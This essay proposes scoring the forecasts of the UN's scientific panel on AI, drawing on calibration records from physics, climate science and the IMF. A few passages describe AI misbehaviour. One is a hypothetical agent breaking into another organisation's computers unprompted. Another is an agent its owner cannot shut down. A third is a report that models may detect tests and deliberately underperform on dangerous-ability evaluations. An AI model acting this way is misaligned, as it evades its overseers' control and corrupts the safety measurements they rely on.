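A panel can learn a great deal about its subject between rounds and stay just as overconfident. Suppose its forecasts in one round miss by 8 units on average and its 90% ranges extend 10 units either side. In the next round, the average miss is 4 units and the ranges extend 5. If the pattern of errors is otherwise the same, the interval score would halve but coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within the ranges, would not change, so a grader should report both.

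Physicists have done something similar with constants of nature such as the speed of light and the mass of the electron. They measure the same constants repeatedly with better instruments, so each precise new value can be used to grade the older ones. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, found that the uncertainties reported with the older values were usually too small. Of 306 estimates of particle properties, 7% had true values outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. In seven smaller sets, the share outside was between 7% and 57%, with a median of 14%.

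*An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis* (Shlyakhter, 1994) compares the recommended value of the electron's mass from 1961 with the one from 1990, which was nearly fifty times as precise. The 1961 value was off by 3.3 times its stated standard error. If the errors had followed a normal distribution, a miss that large would happen about once in a thousand measurements.

Physicists have known for decades that they often understate their uncertainties, but they still do it. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in physics, medicine and other fields. Stated uncertainties in nuclear and particle physics halve about every 15 years, and those for fundamental constants shrink twice as fast. Yet two measurements of the same constant differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty in about 8% of cases. With normally distributed errors, that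 should happen less than once in a million. Measurements of constants made since 2000 were no better in this respect.

Large disagreements were much rarer, however, among the six national laboratories that do the most work on physical standards such as length and mass. But when the same laboratories measured chemicals, such as mercury in salmon, large disagreements were common again. Good calibration in one field did not carry over to another, much as the Canadian analysts' improvement on one task did not carry over to the other.

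Shlyakhter found the same pattern in the US government's energy outlooks when he compared projections for 1990 made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. The later projections had somewhat smaller errors, as expected with a shorter horizon, but they also had narrower ranges, so large errors relative to the range were about as common as before. The outlooks gave no probabilities, so he assumed that each range was meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. That assumption may be wrong, but he applied it to all three editions, so it shouldn't distort the comparison much.

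### Forty years of estimating climate sensitivity

For decades, climate scientists learned a great deal but hardly changed their estimated range for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubles. A US National Academy of Sciences panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first widely used estimate in 1979, and each IPCC report since then has revisited it.

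| Report | Range | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 1990 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | 2.5°C |
| IPCC, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2007 | 2–4.5°C | 3°C |
| IPCC, 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | None |
| IPCC, 2021 | 2.5–4°C | 3°C |

The earliest ranges had no stated probability. The last three are "likely" ranges, with at least a 66% chance of containing the true value. The panel raised the bottom of the range in 2007 and lowered it again in 2013, partly because new studies of recent warming pointed to lower values. The 2021 report combined evidence from clouds and other processes, from measured warming and from ancient climates, and gave a range half as wide as the original.

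Nobody can grade these ranges yet, because the true value is still uncertain. The 2021 range lies inside all six earlier ones, so if it contains the true value, they all did too. That is encouraging, and unlike the record on physical constants. But it would count as one success, not six, because the panels were all estimating the same number. The early ranges may also have been wider than they needed to be.

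The range may have stayed at 1.5 to 4.5°C for so long because each panel looked at the evidence afresh and found that it still supported those numbers. But each panel also knew the previous answer, and may have kept it because changing a famous number takes more justification than keeping it. Outsiders can't tell these explanations apart unless panellists write down their own ranges before they discuss the old one.

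### Agreement is not accuracy

Estimates that stay close to earlier ones can still be wrong, as some measurements in physics have been. Measurements of the speed of light made between 1935 and 1941 agreed on a value 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. Henrion and Fischhoff describe another case, in which six measurements of a quantity reflecting a slight difference between matter and antimatter were made before 1973 and agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations.

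Scientists can bias their results toward what they expect without cheating, because they look hard for mistakes when a result is unexpected but may stop looking once they get the result they expected. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree more than those published further apart, but he did not find this pattern in the medical studies he examined.

The clearest evidence comes from experiments comparing two versions of the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, whose ratio everyone knew should be one. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Henrion and Fischhoff found that the results, though correct, were too close to one. Given the stated uncertainties, there was only about a 1 in 200 chance of such close agreement, so the agreement was partly an illusion.

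Japan's surveys are designed to increase agreement. In the tenth survey, experts answered the first questionnaire in September 2014 and the second in October. The spread of expected dates narrowed for about half of the topics, though little about the future of technology can have become clearer in a month. Among people who answered both times, Yokoo and Koshiba found that about 11% of answers on when a technology would become possible moved towards the most common answer and 5% moved away from it. More than half of the respondents dropped out between the two questionnaires, which may also explain some of the narrowing.

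Moving towards the majority is often sensible, because other experts may know something useful. But a few months before the discovery of high-temperature superconductors in 1986, some experts answering a Japanese survey wrote comments suggesting that a breakthrough might come early, and the combined answer did not reflect these comments. Even if experts agree more in each round, a grader still has to check whether their forecasts are becoming more accurate.

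### New rounds arrive before the old grades

Panels usually write their next round before anyone can grade the last one. The 2001 Japanese survey was graded in 2022, by which time the organisers had published four more surveys. Experts answered the twelfth survey in the summer of 2024. It had about 836 topics and looked ahead to 2055, according to NISTEP's invitation to take part (2024). If the organisers again wait twenty years, they will grade it in about 2044. The IPCC had also published five more assessments before its 1990 projection for 2025 could be checked.

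By the time a panel's forecasts can be graded, many of the original experts have retired, and the panel may use different methods. Lessons from the old grades can also be out of date, like the one from the 1960s that American estimates of Soviet forces were too low. Without grades, a panel can only compare its new forecasts with its old ones, which rewards consistency as much as accuracy.

Some of the delay is avoidable. In the first questionnaire for the tenth Japanese survey, experts expected 865 of 931 topics to become technically possible by 2025. Those dates have now passed, but under the custom of waiting twenty years, nobody would grade the topics until about 2035. Judges could start with the 245 topics first forecast for 2020. The second questionnaire moved 106 of those dates later and nine earlier. If most of the technologies arrived closer to the revised dates, reconsidering made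 the experts' forecasts more accurate as well as more similar.

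## Building scoring into a long-running AI assessment body

A new panel can avoid much of this delay by planning the grading before it publishes its forecasts. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still has time to do so. Its first full annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for its *Preliminary Report*.

### Does the UN panel plan to review its predictions?

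The UN's scientific panel on AI has announced no plan to score its earlier predictions, and its founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), does not require anyone to check them. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Their terms run from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to Minkara, who writes for the UN's information centre in Washington. The members must write one summary report a year and can add thematic briefs, and their co-chairs can update the Assembly up to twice a year.

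In its preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists two next steps: publishing more thematic briefs and taking account of governments' discussions at the yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel also commits to revising its work as the technology changes. But replacing old statements with better ones can make it harder to see what the panel got wrong.

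The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ* calls the panel "an early-warning and foresight mechanism". Scoring would suit that role because, without it, the panel could raise too many or too few alarms for years before anyone noticed.

The UN's AI panel could probably adopt scoring without asking governments for permission. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments couldn't agree on detailed operating principles, so the panel has to write its own procedures.

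There is some urgency, though. Under the resolution, the General Assembly may decide during its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, whether to continue the panel. By then the panel will have published only one full report.

### Two precedents

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and forecasts growth for nearly every economy, set up an Independent Evaluation Office in 2001. The office is independent of IMF management, and its director can't take an IMF staff job afterwards. In 2011 it examined why the IMF had given so little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. It blamed groupthink and a culture that discouraged contrary views, among other things.

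In 2014 the office evaluated the IMF's forecasts. It found that the short-term forecasts were about as accurate as those of private forecasters, but that the IMF had predicted too much growth during recessions and crises and had been too optimistic about some countries that received exceptionally large loans. The office recommended a more structured way of learning from past errors.

The office has lasted, and its criticism has been specific enough to act on. Getting the Fund to act has been harder, and an outside review in 2018 called for stronger follow-up on the office's recommendations. It is also unclear whether the forecasts became more accurate as a result, since some years are much easier to forecast than others.

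The IPCC's best-known outside review took place only once. The panel's 2007 report had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to examine the panel's procedures. The reviewers reported that August that authors had expressed "high confidence" in some statements that had little evidence, and had applied the uncertainty scales to other statements that were too vague to be proved wrong.

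The IPCC made substantial changes, creating an executive committee, adopting a conflict-of-interest policy and setting up a procedure for correcting errors. But the reviewers examined how the IPCC worked rather than how its projections had turned out, and their committee did not stay on to check the next report.

The UN panel needs something between the two, with the permanence and independence of the IMF's office but a much narrower job. The US energy outlooks show that an agency can regularly review its own projections, but outsiders have less reason than the agency does to excuse a wrong projection. Discussion alone is not enough. Lehner and colleagues warn that experts who assess their own work only through critical reviews often learn lessons that measurement shows to be wrong.

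### A procedure for each report

The process should start about three months before publication, when the panel fixes the questions. Twenty of them would form a core that stays the same in every round. The panel's seven working groups could draft these, and the 2026 report already contains figures that would make good starting points:

| Possible core question | Figure in the 2026 report | Possible problem |
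|---|---|---|
| US share of computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters | 75% in 2025 | Companies may keep new clusters secret |
| People using conversational AI each week | Over a billion | Companies count users differently |
| AI-generated child abuse images and videos assessed by the Internet Watch Foundation in a year | More than 8,000 in 2025 | The count may rise because analysts search more |
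| Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, compared with other workers | About 15% lower | The answer depends on the comparison group |

Each report would also have about 30 new questions on current subjects. Governments and outside researchers could suggest these, and the judges could choose among the suggestions, so that the panel does not choose all the questions it is graded on.

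Members would then answer separately, before discussing the questions or seeing anyone else's forecasts. The panel's official forecast would be the median of their answers. Answering 100 questions at five minutes each takes about eight hours. That is a burden for unpaid or part-time experts, but co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that most members attended two or three meetings a week while drafting the preliminary report (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026).

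On the day of the report, the panel would publish every forecast in a public register and lodge a copy with an outside archive. This is an invented entry:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent breaks into another organisation's computers without a person telling it to |
| Period | 1 June to 30 November 2027 |
| What counts | Either organisation confirms it publicly by 31 December 2027 |
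| Panel's forecast | Likely (80%) |
| Middle half of members | 65–90% |
| Dissent | Two members say 30%, because they expect companies to hide such cases |
| Condition | None |
| Baselines filed the same day | Past frequency, 70%; median of several AI forecasters, 85% |

If a company confirms such a break-in, the panel's Brier penalty is 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the AI forecasters, 0.09 for the past frequency and 0.49 for the two dissenters. If nobody confirms one, the dissenters do best, at 0.09. They would get that score even if break-ins had happened in secret, so the register should keep their reasons as well as their probability.

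Recording dissent matters because readers of the report can't tell who disagreed with which part. Panel members affirm only broad agreement with the text. Co-chair Maria Ressa told the General Assembly that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", and that the report would be "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to UN Transcripts. If she is right, members' separate forecasts should be more worrying than the agreed text, and outsiders could use the register to check whether they are.

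Conditional forecasts would have separate probabilities, as in the blackout example, and a note on cause and effect. Alexander points out that asking what will happen if a party wins an election is different from asking what its victory would cause. For example, a panel might correctly forecast more AI accidents in countries that make safety testing compulsory. If governments introduce testing because accidents are already rising, a minister could mistake that forecast for evidence against testing.

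Two judges from outside the panel would decide the outcomes without seeing the probabilities. The resolution lets the panel consult outside experts informally, and Bengio has mentioned setting up a way to do so. Formal judges would probably need a separate rule. The judges should not come from the UN office that supports the panel, because its staff have an interest in the panel's success.

Finally, before work began on the next draft, the judges would tell the authors how often events had happened at each level of probability and which forecasts had been wrong. The judges would also write a page for each report on the last round's scores. The authors could respond to this page but not edit it.

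### What three years would yield

Suppose each report comes with 100 forecasts. The 20 core questions each get a six-month and a one-year forecast, which makes 40. Ten of the core questions also get forecasts at two, five and ten years, which adds 30. The other 30 forecasts each cover one new question, 20 at six months and ten at one year.

The panel could test the system in January 2027 by answering the core questions with a six-month horizon. It already publishes briefs between its reports, such as the one on countries' AI capacity that UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarised in November 2026, so a pilot could accompany the next one. If later annual reports also come out in May, the schedule looks like this:

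| Date | Event | Forecasts filed so far | Forecasts resolved so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | Pilot | 20 | 0 |
| May 2027 | First full report | 120 | 0 |
| January 2028 | Authors get results for the next draft | 120 | 60 |
| May 2028 | Second full report | 220 | 60 |
| January 2029 | Authors get results for the next draft | 220 | 130 |
| May 2029 | Third full report | 320 | 130 |

A one-year forecast filed with one report comes due just as the next report is published, too late to inform it. Only the six-month forecasts give feedback in time. The panel could make all its short forecasts due within six months, but then it would learn even less about longer horizons.

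The pilot would produce 20 results by July 2027, before the General Assembly's 82nd session. That is far too few to show whether the panel forecasts well, but it would show governments that the system works and what it costs. If each judge needs 13 minutes per forecast, as the expert in the FutureSearch test did, two judges can settle all 130 forecasts in about 56 hours of combined work.

By January 2028 the panel could detect only a large bias. If the probabilities are mostly around 30% or 70%, luck alone could make 60 independent forecasts look about 12 percentage points too high or too low on average. With 130 forecasts, the figure falls to about 8 points. Both figures would be larger if the questions were related.

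Improvement would be even harder to detect. Under the same assumptions, comparing the 40 six-month forecasts from May 2027 with the 40 from May 2028 would reliably reveal only a change of about 0.16 or more in the Brier score. After its first three years, the panel would therefore have a usable warning about gross errors and a record for its successors, but it could not tell whether its forecasts were improving.

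### Which choices rest on evidence

Some parts of this design have good experimental support, while others are guesses about what a committee would tolerate.

| Choice | Basis | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers beside words | Evidence | Readers of IPCC sentences understood them better with numbers |
| A median of separate answers | Evidence | Medians beat typical individuals in the 2022 tournament |
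| Baselines filed the same day | Evidence | Experts have lost to simple baselines, and later ones can benefit from hindsight |
| A fixed core of questions | Statistics | Repeated questions can reduce the number needed |
| Calibration results for authors | Some evidence | Such feedback helped in several studies, but not of panels like this one |
| Outside judges who can't see the probabilities | Judgment | It removes an obvious temptation, but the size of the benefit is unknown |
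| Recorded dissent | Judgment | It preserves minority views that a median hides |
| 100 forecasts and five horizons | Judgment | More would be better statistically, but members have limited time |

### Would governments accept numbers?

Governments approve the summaries of IPCC reports, as Oweke notes, and some might refuse to approve a summary that gives an embarrassing outcome a 70% chance. The UN panel doesn't face this problem directly, because its findings don't need UN approval. Governments can still put pressure on it, since they decide whether it continues and the resolution invites them to fund it voluntarily. The US representative has already called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to Euronews (2026).

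The register should therefore be a separate document that carries the members' names and not the UN's endorsement. The IPCC could do the same, with authors filing forecasts that governments neither negotiate nor approve. This would protect the numbers, but governments could more easily ignore a document they had not accepted.

A better objection is that asking 40 members for probabilities produces new data, while the panel's mandate is to synthesise and analyse "existing research". But the panel already makes predictions, such as the one about AI agents, and adding dates and numbers makes them clearer without changing their subject. If members still thought the register exceeded their mandate, an outside institute could survey them and publish the answers, which the panel could cite like any other research.

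The InterAcademy reviewers also raised a scientific concern, advising the IPCC to give numerical probabilities only for well-defined outcomes and only when it had sufficient evidence. A bare "40%" can make a guess look like a measurement. The register can reduce this risk by recording whether each number comes from data, a model or the members' judgment, and how widely the members disagreed. If the number were left out, readers would still guess at the probability themselves.

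### Could experts game the scores?

Experts who expect to be graded might choose trivial questions. Keeping the fixed core of questions and having outsiders choose the new ones limit this. Comparing the experts' scores with baselines also helps, because the baselines score just as well on easy questions.

Hedging is harder to prevent, because members may care more about their reputations than their scores, as the Canadian analysts' caution on important subjects suggests. The panel could publish only the group's scores and give members their own in private. That would also remove the incentive to gamble on coming first. But outsiders couldn't identify the best forecasters, so the panel might at least publish individual scores under code numbers.

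Some members also have a stake in the answers. Oweke reports that four of the 40 have their main job at large American technology companies. They know things that other members don't, so excluding them could make the forecasts worse. For questions about their employers, the register could show the median with and without their forecasts.

### Slow risks, new members and outdated tests

Scoring can do little to test forecasts about the most serious risks, which may take decades to resolve. Ten-year forecasts filed in May 2027 can't be scored until May 2037, more than eight years after the current members' terms end. Good scores on six-month questions wouldn't show whose views on long-term risks are right either, since accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had no clear link to those views.

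The panel can still make its long-range views easier to examine. Its first thematic brief, on the risk of people losing control of AI, "does not predict severe loss of control", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Suppose the panel instead gave a 5% chance of a precisely defined loss of control within ten years. It could also name an early sign, such as an AI agent running for a week on computers that its owner can't shut down, and state in advance how that would change its forecast:

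| By May 2028 | Chance of this | New ten-year forecast |
|---|---|---|
| The early sign appears | 22% | 12% |
| It does not appear | 78% | 3% |

The two possible forecasts, weighted by their chances, average 5%, so the numbers are consistent. In a year, judges can score the 22% forecast and check whether the panel has moved to roughly 12% if the sign appeared, or 3% if it didn't, for the same deadline. If the sign appears and the panel stays at 5%, it should explain why. These checks wouldn't show that 5% was right, but they would reveal a panel that doesn't change its forecasts in response to evidence.

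Turnover is a problem because all 40 terms end on the same day. In the schedule above, the January 2029 results would reach the outgoing members a few weeks before they leave, and different people would publish the next report. The simplest remedy is to stagger appointments, which the General Assembly would have to arrange. The panel itself could invite former members to answer the core questions again in May 2029. If old and new members gave similar forecasts, any change since 2028 would probably reflect events rather than the new membership. New members should answer before seeing the old forecasts, because otherwise their answers may stay close to those forecasts.

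AI tests go out of date even faster than panels do. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95% by the time of the preliminary report. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A five-year forecast of either score would now contain little information, because both have hardly any room left to rise.

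The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also notes that models may have memorised the answers to tests, or may recognise that they are being tested and deliberately do badly when the test measures dangerous abilities. Most core questions should therefore concern events and quantities outside the laboratory. When the panel does use a test, it should name the version. It should introduce a replacement before the old test becomes too easy, and ask about both for at least one round. It should keep forecasts about the old test in the register until they resolve, because deleting them would hide its largest underestimates.

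### What AI forecasters could supply

AI systems now forecast ordinary questions about as well as the best people, so some governments may wonder why they need 40 experts. Alexander notes that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while an AI system can answer a new question immediately. It could update every forecast in the register each week and alert members when one changed sharply.

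It could also explore far more combinations of conditions than a committee. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a certain law passes or a certain chip becomes available, can combine in 1,024 ways, too many to ask a panel of 40 professors to forecast. But it is unclear how good the answers would be, since AI systems have done worse on conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, to study whether AI systems understand causes. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, which is impossible with a real country.

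For now, AI forecasters are best used as a baseline and a source of second opinions. The panel should use systems from several companies, because many of its questions will concern those companies' products. Members should file their own forecasts before seeing the AI forecasts. Otherwise they may copy them, and the comparison would then show nothing about what the experts know.

Even if the AI systems forecast better than its members, the panel would still be needed to decide which questions matter to countries with little influence over AI, and to explain the answers in a way that governments trust. Members may also know about local conditions that are poorly covered in the data AI systems learn from. By January 2030 the schedule would have produced 210 resolved forecasts, which could be used to test whether that knowledge helps. If averaging the panel's probabilities with the AI systems'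 gives no better score than the AI systems get alone, the panel should use the AI systems' probabilities for questions of that kind and spend its members' eight hours on other work.
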